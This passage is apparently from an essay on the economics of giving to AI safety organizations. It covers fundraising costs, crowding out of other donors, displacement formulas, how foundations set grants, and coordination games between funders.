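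Giving up $757 to save $141 makes sense only if every $141 of recorded fundraising spending carries at least another $616 in hidden costs, such as worry, distraction and postponed work. If managers are choosing well, those hidden costs must exist, which would support Zvi. But managers may not be choosing well. Andreoni and Payne suggest that they see fundraising as a "necessary evil", and that they may also fear bad ratings from watchdogs, which mark charities down for spending too much on it. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, adds that most charities set a target for the year and more or less stop fundraising when they reach it, even if another dollar of effort would bring in more than a dollar. A donor who hoped to fund extra work would then find that much of her money had instead let the staff do less fundraising.

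The loss to the charity also overstates the loss to the world, because fundraising partly moves money from one charity to another. Some of the missing $757 may have gone to other good causes.

These figures are rough. The margin of error around the $757 estimate runs from about $180 to $1,340, and the estimate changes with the types of charity in the sample. Andreoni reports that he and Payne found that donations in Canada fell by nearly the whole amount of the grant, and that reduced fundraising accounted for 64% of the fall. People who gave directly gave more after a grant. The fall in individual giving came entirely from events such as gala dinners, so charities there may have saved on fundraising when they dropped a whole event.

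British lottery grants had a different effect. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for grants above £60,000, including cases where one charity won and another with a similar or better score lost. Winners' total income rose, with no sign that their other income fell in response. Charities with incomes under £1 million seemed to gain the most other income, and the gain lasted well beyond the year of the award. The grants usually paid for a distinct new activity, so charities couldn't use the money to cover existing costs and fundraise less. Money for growth therefore seems to raise a charity's income without reducing its fundraising much.

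AI safety organizations differ from all these charities, and a government grant is much larger than a gift of $1,000. But AI safety organizations also have to choose whether to use each extra dollar to do more or to fundraise less.

### What $1,000 saves

Suppose an organization's staff spend 800 hours a year raising $2 million. If an hour of their time is worth $100, the fundraising costs $80,000, or 4 cents per dollar raised. A $1,000 gift that lets them raise $1,000 less from other donors saves 0.4 hours, or $40.

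A director's hour may be worth ten times as much, because nobody else can set the research agenda or persuade a good candidate to join. If she does all the fundraising, the cost rises to 40 cents per dollar and the gift saves $400. Usually she does only part of it. If she spends 200 of the 800 hours, raising the money costs $260,000 and the gift saves $130.

These averages assume that fundraising hours fall in proportion to the target, but they rarely do. Staff write the same annual letter whether they need $2,000,000 or $1,999,000. Most gifts of $1,000 will save no time, but occasionally one will let the organization drop a whole campaign, just as a small gift might be enough to make the $200,000 researcher affordable.

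Suppose the organization plans an autumn appeal to raise its last $50,000, and the appeal takes 150 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $15,000. Someone who gives $50,000 in the summer lets the organization cancel the appeal, which saves 30 cents per dollar given. If a donor gives $1,000 and thinks the remaining shortfall is equally likely to be any amount up to $50,000, her gift has a 1 in 50 chance of making the appeal unnecessary, for an expected saving of $300. If 30 of the 150 hours belong to a director whose time is worth $1,000 an hour, the appeal costs $42,000 and the expected saving from her gift is $840.

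| Invented case | Cost of raising a dollar | What $1,000 saves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do all the fundraising at $100 an hour | 4 cents | $40 |
| The director does a quarter of it at $1,000 an hour | 13 cents | $130 |
| The director does all of it at $1,000 an hour | 40 cents | $400 |
| The gift may cancel an appeal run by staff | 30 cents | $300 in expectation |
| The gift may cancel an appeal that also takes 30 hours of the director's time | 84 cents | $840 in expectation |

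The saving can't go much above $1,000, because if the appeal cost more than the $50,000 it raised, a sensible director would cancel it with or without the gift.

A donor can compare these savings with her other options. The organization in the report's first table did an average of 2.5 units of good per $1,000. If staff put their recovered time to equally good use, $40 worth of it does 0.1 units and $400 worth does 1 unit. Her best alternative offered 1.5 units, so if she counts only the staff time, her gift does more good than the alternative only in the $840 case, at 2.1 units. However, this comparison leaves out the $1,000 that other donors can then use elsewhere, which in most of these cases matters more than the staff time.

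### Which gifts bring the most relief

A director can change her plans if a donation is large enough to spare her a fundraising campaign or a grant application. For the organization that spends $2 million a year, a promise of $1 million covers six months, so she can skip a grant round or start a project that won't have results by the next deadline. A single $1,000 gift is too small to let her do either.

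In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, Rowe compares three ways to raise $1 million. An organization could get $850,000 from one donor and the rest from others, $25 each from 40,000 people, or $10,000 each from 100 people. He prefers the 100 donors, because the organization can keep them informed with a few dozen emails a year and survive if several of them leave. Relying on one large donor takes less effort but leaves the organization dependent on that donor's decision. He thinks most organizations couldn't attract 40,000 donors.

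Early gifts can also do more. Rowe was spending about $300 a month of his own money on his animal welfare group, out of a salary of about $35,000, when a donor gave around $500. That was enough to buy supplies or hire a contractor for a project, and he says it changed the group's course. His group was far from well-funded, so the story is weak evidence for giving to organizations that are. But timing within the year matters for well-funded organizations too. A gift in June can lower the target of an autumn appeal, while the same gift in late December arrives after staff have done that year's fundraising and can help only with next year's.

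A recurring gift saves about as many hours per dollar as a single one, but the director can include it in her forecast before the year begins, and she doesn't have to win the donor over again. Before he worked in effective altruism, Rowe raised money for an animal shelter, where he would spend a year courting one donor for a minor gift. A donor who sets up a monthly payment and never needs reminding spares the staff that work.

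Gifts also take time to handle. At 4 cents per dollar, a $1,000 gift saves 24 minutes of fundraising. If staff spend ten minutes recording it, sending a receipt and writing a thank-you note, the net saving is 14 minutes. A $25 gift saves 36 seconds, so it takes more time to handle than it saves unless software does nearly everything. At two minutes each, Rowe's 40,000 gifts of $25 would take more than 1,300 hours to process. His 100 gifts of $10,000 would take 100 hours even if staff spent an hour on each.

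Restrictions and questions quickly use up the time a gift saves. An hour spent reporting on how the organization used a restricted $1,000 gift takes more than twice the time the gift saved, as does an hour-long call with the director before the donor decides. Even a half-hour call takes more time than the gift saves.

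## How other donors react when a gap is filled

When a gift means an organization needs $1,000 less from its other donors, those donors have $1,000 more to use elsewhere. What they do with it can matter more than what the organization does with the gift.

### How displacement works

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 in March to a group that gets half its income from a foundation. When the group applies for its next grant in September, it has $1,000 more than it otherwise would. It may ask the foundation for $1,000 less. If it asks for the usual amount, the foundation may notice the larger balance and trim the grant. Some funders also ask applicants what would happen without a grant, to avoid paying for work another donor would cover. If the grant shrinks by $1,000, the foundation can give that money to the best applicant it would otherwise have turned down, or keep it for a later year.

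This chain can break in several places. If the gift arrives in October, the foundation has already settled the grant, so it can't respond until the next round. The group may also spend the $1,000 on something extra and apply for the same grant as before. Rounding, like the cost of a new hire, makes no difference on average. If the foundation rounds its grants to the nearest $25,000, the gift has about a 1 in 25 chance of moving the grant by $25,000. Nobody can observe f directly, because it depends on what the foundation would have given if the donor had kept her money.

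Let s be the value of a surplus dollar at the organization, and b the value of a dollar in whatever the displaced donor funds instead. Both are fractions of what a dollar of the organization's planned work achieves. Each dollar of the gift is then worth

(1 − f)·s + f·b

Suppose other donors respond to a $1,000 gift by moving $600 of their own money elsewhere (f = 0.6). The organization then has $400 more than it would have had. If each extra dollar does 0.7 times as much good as a dollar of its planned work (s = 0.7), that $400 does as much good as $280 of planned work. If each dollar moved elsewhere does 0.8 times as much good (b = 0.8), the $600 is equivalent to $480. The gift is therefore worth $760 of planned work, or 0.76 per dollar, compared with 0.70 if other donors had not moved any money.

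The formula equals s + f·(b − s), so more displacement raises the value of a gift when b is greater than s and lowers it when b is less than s. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Case | No displacement (f = 0) | f = 0.6 | Full displacement (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.7, b = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| s = 0.7, b = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| s = 0.16, b = 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
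| s = 0.7, b = 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0 |

The third row shows the organization from the report's first table, where surplus money does 0.4 units of good per $1,000, compared with an average of 2.5 for its planned work. Anyone who gives to an organization with so little useful work left to fund should hope that other donors give less as a result. In the last row, the displaced donor spends the money on a holiday, so the gift loses most or all of its value.

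The value of b also depends on who is judging. One donor to animal charities especially liked a group that works to improve the treatment of chickens. He thought the average grant from a fund that supported the group was a third to a half as good, because the fund also paid for work he had doubts about. If his gift led the fund to move the same amount to its other grants, he would get a third to a half of the value he hoped for. An AI safety donor who favours policy work has the same problem if the foundation reacting to her gift prefers technical research.

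This calculation should also include the time staff save on fundraising. In the earlier examples, raising a dollar usually cost between 4 and 13 cents. If the organization asks other donors for $600 less, the saved time adds about 0.02 to 0.08 to the value of each dollar given, provided staff use that time as well as they use their planned budget. But staff save no time if the foundation reduces its grant after reading a full application.

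### The theory that gifts cancel out

Economists have studied displacement for decades under the name "crowding out". Their work starts from a result about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. A donor who cares about AI safety likewise benefits from other people's gifts to it.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving income between people who already contribute to a public good doesn't change the total they contribute. Suppose Ann and Ben have $9,000 each and both support one charity. Each gives until the amount they keep equals the charity's total income. They give $3,000 each, so the charity has $6,000 and each of them keeps $6,000. If $1,000 of Ann's income goes to Ben instead, Ann cuts her gift to $2,000 and Ben raises his to $4,000. The charity and both donors still have $6,000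 each.

Warr's proof doesn't need Ann and Ben to have the same tastes. Each person contributes until another dollar would be worth as much to her in private spending as in the public good. Once you know the total G that everyone contributes, this balance tells you how much each person spends on herself. Call that amount cᵢ(G) for person i. Adding up everyone's budget gives

Y − G = c₁(G) + c₂(G) + … + cₙ(G)

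where Y is their total income. Individual incomes have dropped out of the equation, so the total can't depend on who has the money. Anyone who receives an extra $1,000 contributes all of it, and anyone who loses $1,000 contributes that much less.

This holds only if everyone affected was already contributing and no one loses more than she was giving. Ann can't cut her gift by $4,000 if she was giving $3,000. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers change who contributes, and therefore the total contributed. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, use a more general model and find that the result also fails if a transfer involves someone who wasn't contributing.

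Unlike a transfer between existing donors, a gift from a new donor adds money. If Cara, who has never supported the charity, gives it $1,000, Ann and Ben will cut their gifts by a total of $667. The charity ends up with $333 more, so f is about 0.67. With n donors like Ann and Ben, f is n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for ten donors and 0.99 for a hundred. So if other donors care only about a charity's total income, a new donor's gift to a charity with many donors adds almost nothing to that income.

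However, Ann and Ben spend the $667 on themselves, so b is close to zero from Cara's point of view, which is the worst case for displacement. A foundation that has committed its money to good causes will probably move it to another grant instead, and this is the main reason displacement might be harmless. The model that predicts the most displacement leaves this possibility out.

Warr's model also has only one voluntarily funded public good, and he notes that his proof doesn't directly extend to several. But AI safety donors choose among many organizations. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that with many public goods, voluntary giving typically produces too little in total and the wrong mix. So a donor can't assume that the money her gift frees will go where it is needed most.

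### Why the offset is usually partial

Faias and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Andreoni that if people cared only about a charity's total income, only the richest of a large number of potential donors would contribute. Andreoni later pointed out that this poorly describes the American Red Cross or National Public Radio, which many people support. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, similarly concluded that the assumption has "untenable implications" and that economists should look again at why people give.

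Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that donors also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called warm glow. If Ann learns about Cara's $1,000, she worries less about the charity but would still get as much satisfaction from giving to it herself. She therefore cuts her gift by less than $1,000, so displacement is incomplete.

Even a moderate warm glow makes f much smaller in the example. Suppose Ann and Ben care about their own gifts half as much as they care about the charity's total. (Each maximizes log x + log G + ½ log g, where x is what they keep, g is what they give, and G is the charity's total.) They now give $4,500 each. When Cara adds $1,000, they cut their gifts by a combined $236, so f is 0.24 instead of 0.67.

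Experiments give some support to both theories. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, researchers tested Warr's result by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. They found no effect on the group's total contribution, as Warr predicts, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than his theory predicts. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) found that displacement fell as other people gave more. Warm glow predicts this, because a donor who sees the need mostly met gives largely for her own satisfaction. But they found that warm glow was weak overall.

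Displacement is probably lower among ordinary donors than in a laboratory, where people can see what everyone else contributed. Most supporters of an AI safety group will never learn that a stranger gave it $1,000. In the American charities that Andreoni and Payne studied, donations fell after a grant mainly because the charities did less fundraising. Uncertainty doesn't always reduce displacement, though. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors have private information, they may offset someone else's contribution partly, fully or more than fully.

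Warr's model describes a professional grantmaker better than Andreoni's does, because her job is to care about what the field achieves, whoever pays for it, and she reads budgets before making a grant. For a small donor, f therefore depends mostly on whether the organization has a large funder and how that funder sets its grants.

### The dispute of 2021

In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Some people concluded that small gifts no longer mattered. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, describes this as a worry about contributing "a fraction of a fraction" of what large donors had yet to give away.

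Todd replied that a small donor could do roughly as much good per dollar as a large foundation with a full-time research staff. His example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If you give the center $1,000, it may have $1,000 more to spend, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of the foundation's grant. Or the foundation may give the center $1,000 less next time and spend that money on something else of similar value.

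In the formula, Todd was saying that s and b are about equal. If they are, f doesn't matter, because the gift has the same value wherever the money ends up. A foundation that divides its money well would make s and b about equal, since it would keep moving money between grantees until the last dollar did equal good at each.

The blog Applied Divinity Studies replied that this depends on how the foundation decides what to spend. If it gives away a fixed amount each year, $1,000 freed by a small donor's gift soon goes to a different grant. But it might instead fund everything above a certain standard, or everything good that its staff have time to evaluate. In either case, the extra $1,000 would stay in the bank that year. In the extreme case, a gift to a charity is in effect a gift to Dustin Moskovitz. Todd himself estimated that the movement was spending only about 1% of its capital a year,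 which made a fixed annual budget seem unlikely.

This objection resembles Warr's theorem. When other contributors fully offset a gift, the charity's income stays the same and they have more money, as if the donor had given it to them directly. Such a transfer can still be worthwhile. Faias and colleagues describe a case with three people, only one of whom contributes to a public good. If the other two give her $1 each, she contributes more, and all three can end up better off if the extra contribution is worth more than $1 to each of the two who paid. Similarly, a gift to Moskovitz could do good if it led him to give more away.

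Todd thought large donors would eventually spend the money that small donations free up. Large donors intend to give away most of their money, so when more arrives they lower their standard a little and fund more. In his invented example, donors with $10 billion spend $1 billion on projects that do 1,000 units of good per dollar and the other $9 billion on projects that do 100. If small donors add $1 million, it also does 100 units per dollar. That is below the large donors' average of 190, but it matches what their last $1 million does.

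He also considered timing. Suppose a large donor plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors have another $1 billion between them. If the small donors give all of it in the first year, the large donor should give only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. In the first year f is 0.9, but by the end of the decade all the money has gone to good causes.

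Someone who expects powerful AI soon will find that decade too long. One reader of the exchange objected to Todd that private spending on AI research had been growing by 27% a year and that safety work didn't seem to be keeping up. Suppose the displaced money waits two years before the foundation spends it. If a project loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, b falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and the gift in the main example is worth 0.67 instead of 0.76. If the project loses 30% a year, b falls to 0.39 and the gift is worth 0.52. If the money waits ten years at the 30% rate, b is close to zero and the gift is worth only 0.29, nearly all of it from the $400 that stayed with the organization.

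Another reader doubted that s was as high as Todd assumed. A research group spends most of its money on salaries and may already have hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, so the next dollar could do far less good than the last one. Todd answered that returns fall gradually, and that even if one group has a sharp limit, the whole field doesn't. This is a fair answer about b, because the foundation can look across the field, but it doesn't help with s, which depends on the one group that received the gift.

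The same reader also saw how a small donation could do more good than the foundation's last dollar. A foundation may leave part of a funding gap unfilled because it doesn't want the organization to depend on it, even though it thinks more money would do a lot of good. A $1,000 donation at that point funds work the foundation would have liked to support.

Todd was right that displaced money usually keeps some value, but it might go unspent for a long time, as noted in the reply, or disappear. A large part of the wealth that Todd counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The value of b turned out to be zero for money that small gifts had left with him.

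Giving What We Can thought both sides had a point. Giving might have become less valuable compared with some careers, but that didn't mean the movement had all the money it needed.

### Rules that large funders use

A large funder can decide in advance how to respond to other donors. GiveWell and Good Ventures have considered three approaches, known as funging, matching and splitting. In the table, an organization needs $1 million and other donors give it x dollars. The last column again uses 0.7 for s and 0.8 for b.

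| Rule | What the foundation gives | Displacement share (f) | Value of another dollar from a small donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $1 million minus x | 1 | 0.80 |
| Matching, dollar for dollar | x, up to $500,000 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Splitting, half each | $500,000 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under funging, the foundation fills whatever gap remains, so a small gift has no effect on the organization. All of the gift's value comes from the next-best grant the foundation makes with the money it saves. Funging also gives other donors a reason to hold back and let the foundation pay.

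Matching makes f negative, because each small gift brings in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Donors tend to like this because their $1,000 becomes $2,000, but other projects lose the foundation's $1,000. For each dollar donated, the organization gains two dollars worth 0.7 each and other projects lose one worth 0.8, which leaves 0.6. A genuine match therefore makes a gift to an overfunded organization less valuable, since an unmatched dollar would be worth 0.7. If the organization is short of money and s is 1, the same match raises the value of each donated dollar to 1.2.

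Some matches aren't genuine. The head of one small animal charity said its matching donor gives nothing unless others do, but that he had worked for organizations that knew they would get the "matching" money regardless. A match that would be given regardless doesn't change f.

Under splitting, the foundation pays its half this year whatever the small donor gives, but her gift can reduce what the foundation pays next year. If small donors give $100,000 more than their half, the organization carries the money over, and next year's gap is $900,000. The foundation's half is then $450,000, which is $50,000 less than before, so f is 0.5. The foundation could prevent this by promising half of the budget instead of half of the gap.

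A cap on one funder's share of an organization's funding works like a matching grant. In 2021 Open Philanthropy said it typically avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding. Under that limit, an organization that has raised $400,000 from others can receive at most $400,000 from Open Philanthropy, and another $1,000 from a small donor lets Open Philanthropy add $1,000. If the cap is a share c of total funding, each outside dollar lets the funder give another c/(1 − c) dollars. A cap of one third allows 50 cents, and a cap of 80% allows $4.

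The foundation gives the extra money only if the cap is what stops it from giving more. The cap is almost certainly not what limits the foundation when an organization already has its whole budget. It has given what it thinks the work needs, so more money from others is likely to reduce the foundation's next grant. A cap therefore increases the effect of small gifts mainly at organizations that are short of money.

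The head of a Turkish charity for farmed animals has described both situations. In its first two years, large funders were willing to give more than it asked for, so when an individual donated, the charity asked those funders for less. Later, its main funder rarely made grants above $100,000 and gave less than the charity requested, so individual gifts helped it grow. Its f fell from near 1 to a much lower value because it now needed more than its main funder would give.

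Caps are also less strict in practice than they sound. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* page lists over £20 million in total from Coefficient Giving and no more than £2 million from any other single donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method called the S-process. Several recommenders study the applicants, and each specifies a curve showing how the value of another dollar to an organization falls as its grant grows. These curves help determine how much each applicant receives. Because the method makes marginal value explicit, it helps show how displacement could work.

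Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to an organization is worth 1, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $500,000. If the fund has enough money to support everything worth at least 0.4 per dollar, the organization receives $300,000. Then a small donor gives it $1,000. If the recommender counts that gift toward the $300,000, the grant falls to $299,000, and f is 1. The fund spends the other $1,000 on projects that are also worth about 0.4 per dollar. Here s and b are equal, as Todd assumed, because the fund stops giving to every organization at the same value per dollar.

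If the gift arrives after the recommenders have drawn their curves, f is zero for that round. If an organization's other income already covers everything above the 0.4 line, the fund will give it nothing, so there is no grant for a small gift to displace. The donor then gets only s, which may be well below 0.4. Displacement protects a donor from low marginal value only while a good funder is still giving to the same organization.

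### When small gifts attract larger ones

Gifts can also lead other people to give more. The first small donations to Rowe's animal welfare group paid for its first real research projects. In 2018, a fundraiser brought in several gifts of a few thousand dollars and one of about $20,000. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, soon gave the group $40,000, and it hired its first staff.

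The small early gifts may have helped the group get the grant. They paid for published research, which gave EA Funds something to judge, and by then the group had about 50 supporters. But EA Funds might have noticed the group anyway, so the order of events doesn't prove that the gifts caused the grant.

The head of a young charity that takes legal action for chickens similarly reported that the more it raised, the easier it became to raise money. Some grantmakers wanted to see many donors, and some preferred groups that had already raised a certain amount. One small funder turned the charity down partly because it had raised too much, but the charity's head thought larger gifts from others outweighed that loss.

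A small gift can also attract money by widening an organization's later funding gap. If a one-off gift of $25,000 pays for a new employee, the organization will need another $25,000 next year to keep her. A funder who likes her work may then make a larger grant than it would otherwise have considered, which is the reverse of displacement.

Suppose each dollar attracts another 50 cents, so that f is −0.5. With s at 0.7 and b at 0.8, the gift is worth 0.65, less than the 0.70 it would be worth if nobody reacted. For a young group with an s of 1.2, it is worth 1.40. Attracting money to an organization is good only if that organization can use it better than the projects that lose it. Fundraisers who boast of "leverage" often leave out what those projects could have done with the money.

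Funders of an established organization have already read its research and met its staff, so they learn almost nothing from seeing it receive another $1,000. This is consistent with the British lottery grants, where charities with incomes below £1 million seemed to attract the most additional money. A small gift to a well-funded AI safety group probably attracts too little money from other donors to matter.

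### New money from AI companies

Donors can't rely on estimates of f and b from a year ago. Anthropic is due to go public in November 2026, and restrictions on employees' shares will last until spring 2027. If the co-founders gave away even 2% of their $112 billion in pledges each year, they would give about $2.2 billion annually, roughly double what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of that money may go to other causes, and the shares could lose value before anyone sells them.

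The pledges will probably raise f at the best-known organizations. A newly rich donor without research staff is likely to start with organizations she recognizes, and she will ask whether they need money. If an organization says its budget and reserve are full, she can give elsewhere. A small gift can displace money from any donor who would otherwise have filled the gap, as the n/(n + 1) rule illustrates.

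The restrictions delay this reaction, because many employees have little giving to cut until they can sell their shares. Warr's theorem likewise covers only people who already contribute. A group that needs $50,000 for salaries this winter can't pay them with shares that someone hopes to sell in April. A gift that keeps the group going until then displaces little, although with a firm promise from a future donor, the group may be able to borrow or draw on its reserve instead.

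An organization with a full reserve is different. If it banks a $1,000 gift in December, its accounts will still show the money in the spring, when the new donors are deciding where to give. Their reaction then determines f. A small donor who sees that nobody else is giving this month may wrongly conclude that her gift displaces nothing.

The expected money could also affect existing foundations before it arrives. If Coefficient Giving thinks others will pay for much of the field's work in 2028, it has a reason to spend its own money sooner, on projects it would once have considered slightly too weak. That would lower the standard that determines b, but displaced money would also be spent sooner. For a donor who discounts a project's value by 30% for each year of delay, spending a year earlier makes up for a drop in quality of up to 30%.

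Whether foundations can spend faster depends on their staff. If 45 grantmakers, the middle of Hazell's guess, place $1 billion a year, each handles about $22 million, and placing another $2 billion a year at the same rate would take 90 more grantmakers. Experienced grantmakers would have less time for grants while they trained the new ones. Applied Divinity Studies had this situation in mind, in which a foundation funds everything good that it has time to evaluate and leaves the rest of its money unspent.

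A shortage of grantmaking staff can lower or raise f. A busy grantmaker may not adjust a grant when an applicant raises $5,000 more than expected, which lowers f. But she may also save time by asking a few organizations she knows well how much they can use and filling whatever gap they report, which is funging and puts f close to 1. Either way, b falls, because the money she doesn't grant may sit unused until someone has time to find a use for it.

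She could instead make larger grants to the same organizations. That would distribute the money quickly, but the organizations would spend the extra money on lower priorities, so s would fall as well.

Money left with a rich donor could also be lost in a crash. If a donor's fortune has a 10% chance of falling by 80%, as in the estimate Chen reported for the leading AI companies, the expected loss is 8%, which lowers a b of 0.8 to 0.74. The real harm is larger, because the money would disappear when organizations needed it most. A surplus that an AI safety group had already banked would survive the crash. This is one of the better reasons to want f to be low, even for a group that has no immediate use for the money.

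Suppose a donor gives $1,000 in December 2026 to a famous organization with a full reserve. New donors are watching its accounts, so f is 0.8. A surplus dollar is worth 0.7 (s), and displaced money would be worth 0.8 if someone spent it at once. If that money sits unspent for a year and loses 30% of its value, b is 0.56 and each dollar she gives is worth 0.59. If she gives instead to an equally good group that the new donors haven't heard of and that can't yet cover its planned work, s is 1 and f is 0.1. With the same b, each dollar is worth 0.96.

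## What organizations learn when donors fund only the last gap

Donors who fund only the last gap favour groups that still need money for their planned work. If many donors choose this way, directors will learn that leaving good work unfunded brings in more money than securing its funding. Zvi makes this argument and adds that such donors punish organizations that run lean or protect their core work. He says a donor who always insists on being the funder of last resort is "defecting".

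### An appeal for the core

An organization might have $500,000 of its own and two projects that cost $500,000 each. Its core project does 10 units of good, and a new one would do 3. If the director spends the organization's money on the core project and asks donors to fund the new one, their donations do 3 units of good. If she spends it on the new project and asks donors to save the core one, their donations appear to do 10.

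A gift of $500,000 lets the organization run both projects, for a total of 13 units. How much the gift adds depends on what the director would do without it.

| | She covers the core | She leaves the core open but would switch | She leaves the core open and can't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the appeal seems to be worth | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Good done with the gift | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Good done without the gift | 10 | 10 | 3 |
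| What the gift adds | 3 | 3 | 10 |

A sensible director who fails to raise money for the core will drop the new project and save the core. So a donor should ask what the director would cut without the gift. That is the new project, worth 3, whichever project the appeal names.

Donors who don't ask this will make worse choices. If another group could do 5 units of good with $500,000, a donor who believes the appeal gives up 5 units to get 3. She also passes over any organization that has already funded its core work and honestly asks for money for its next project.

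Sometimes the core really is in danger, for example because a foundation restricted its grant to the new project and the director can't move the money. The gift then adds 10, and a donor who assumed the director was bluffing would be wrong to refuse. Zvi's top recommendation is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley. He writes that it would be a major unforced error if either were unable to continue. He may well be right, but a donor still needs to know whether Lightcone would cut something else before closing either one.

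Saving money can also reduce the donations an organization receives. If a director runs a project budgeted at $500,000 for $400,000, she has $100,000 left over. A donor who fills exactly the remaining gap will then give $100,000 less, so the organization keeps none of the savings.

### Bluffs and rescues

Public agencies have a well-known version of this tactic. *‘Washington Monument Syndrome’* recounts how George Hartzog, director of the US National Park Service, responded to budget cuts in 1968 by closing the Grand Canyon, the Washington Monument and other sites two days a week. The public protested, and the government restored the money. Econlib (2013) quotes the economist Richard Stroup, who finds it hard to imagine a private firm cutting its most popular product in hard times, because it would lose too much business to competitors. Donors can leave a nonprofit as easily as customers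 can leave a firm, but they don't use the services they pay for, so they may not notice that a director chose a cut to influence them.

A painful cut doesn't prove a bluff, though. Econlib concedes that shorter park hours are a reasonable choice for a government that has to cut non-essential services.

Figlio and O'Sullivan (2001), in *The Local Response to Tax Limitation Measures*, looked for manipulation in cities under statewide tax limits. Where local voters could override the limit, cities tended to cut teachers and police relatively heavily and administrators relatively little. The pattern was most common in cities run by city managers instead of strong mayors. This supports Zvi's mechanism, since cities seem to have cut what voters valued where voters could restore the funding. It is weaker evidence about nonprofits, which may depend on a few well-informed funders who would resent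 an obvious bluff.

Asking what a sensible director would cut protects a donor against bluffs. It doesn't help if the director has already signed contracts for the new project and can no longer move the money, because then the core program will close without a gift. The donor knows that the director caused this danger and will probably do it again if the donor gives.

Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, after James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay from 1975. Someone who always helps people in need can give them a reason to stay in need. Here is how the dilemma looks for a donor whose best alternative is still worth 5:

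- If she rescues the core every year, the organization's two projects do 13 units of good a year.
- If she refuses this year, the organization does only 3 units, and her money does 5 elsewhere, for a total of 8.
- If her refusal persuades the director to cover the core from then on, each later year is worth 15, with 10 from the core and 5 from the alternative.

Refusing loses 5 units now and gains 2 in each later year, so the total gain exceeds the loss in the third later year. According to ProMarket, Buchanan's dilemma is partly about the "strategic courage" to accept that kind of loss. A donor who thinks the next two years will be decisive for AI has less reason to refuse, because the gains by then would not make up for the loss.

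*Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds to a model of the dilemma a dislike of helping people who don't reciprocate, and argues that altruism alone can't explain the dilemma. Many donors would probably feel that way about a director who had deliberately put her organization's core at risk. But a donor who cares only about results should refuse to help her only if the later gain is large enough to justify it.

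The director can expect a rescue without ever having seen one. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the position of state-owned firms in socialist economies, which had little reason to avoid losses because they expected the state to cover them. A donor who always saves endangered projects softens a nonprofit's budget constraint in the same way, but so does a donor who keeps giving to organizations she admires however they spend the money. Kornai's idea therefore counts against last-resort funding without supporting overfunding. It is a reason for donors to decide in advance what they will pay for and keep to that decision.

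### When two funders wait for each other

Zvi's word "defecting" comes from game theory, and it fits best when several funders want the same programme to survive. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from 2014, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap if necessary. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

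Suppose a programme costs 4 and is worth 10 to each donor. The cost stands for the good the money would do elsewhere. The donors decide at the same time whether to pay, and if both pay, they split the cost. The table shows what Alice gets.

| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | 8 | 6 |
| Alice waits | 10 | 0 |

If Alice is sure that Bob will wait, she should pay, because 6 is better than 0. If she is sure that he will pay, she should wait, because 10 is better than 8. One stable outcome is that Alice always pays and Bob never does, and another is the reverse. But they can't work out from the game which of them should pay.

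There is also an outcome in which they behave alike and each leaves the decision to chance. Let p be the probability that Bob pays. If Alice pays, she expects 8p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 2p. If she waits, she expects 10p. She is willing to leave her choice to chance only if the two are equal:

6 + 2p = 10p, so p = 3/4

The same reasoning applies to Bob. Each waits with probability 1/4, so there is a 1 in 16 chance that both wait and the programme fails. Each gets 7.5 on average, compared with 8 if they had agreed to share the cost.

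More expensive programmes fail more often. With two funders and a cost of 8, each pays a third of the time and the programme fails 4 times in 9, although it would be worth 20 to them together. Adding a funder doesn't help. With three funders and a cost of 4, each pays about 52% of the time and the programme fails about 1 time in 9.

Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A funder known for never paying first can benefit, because the others will see that they have to pay. That is a good reason for Zvi to call the habit defecting. But if a programme depends on two such funders, it closes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes a similar failure, in which two donors have the same favourite, but each leaves it to the other and gives to a second choice, so the favourite gets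 nothing.

Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) criticizes foundations that won't support a group until another funder they trust has approved it. These foundations want reassurance more than they want someone else to pay, but the group goes without money while they wait. It suggests that foundations review their past grants to see how often they were among the first to give.

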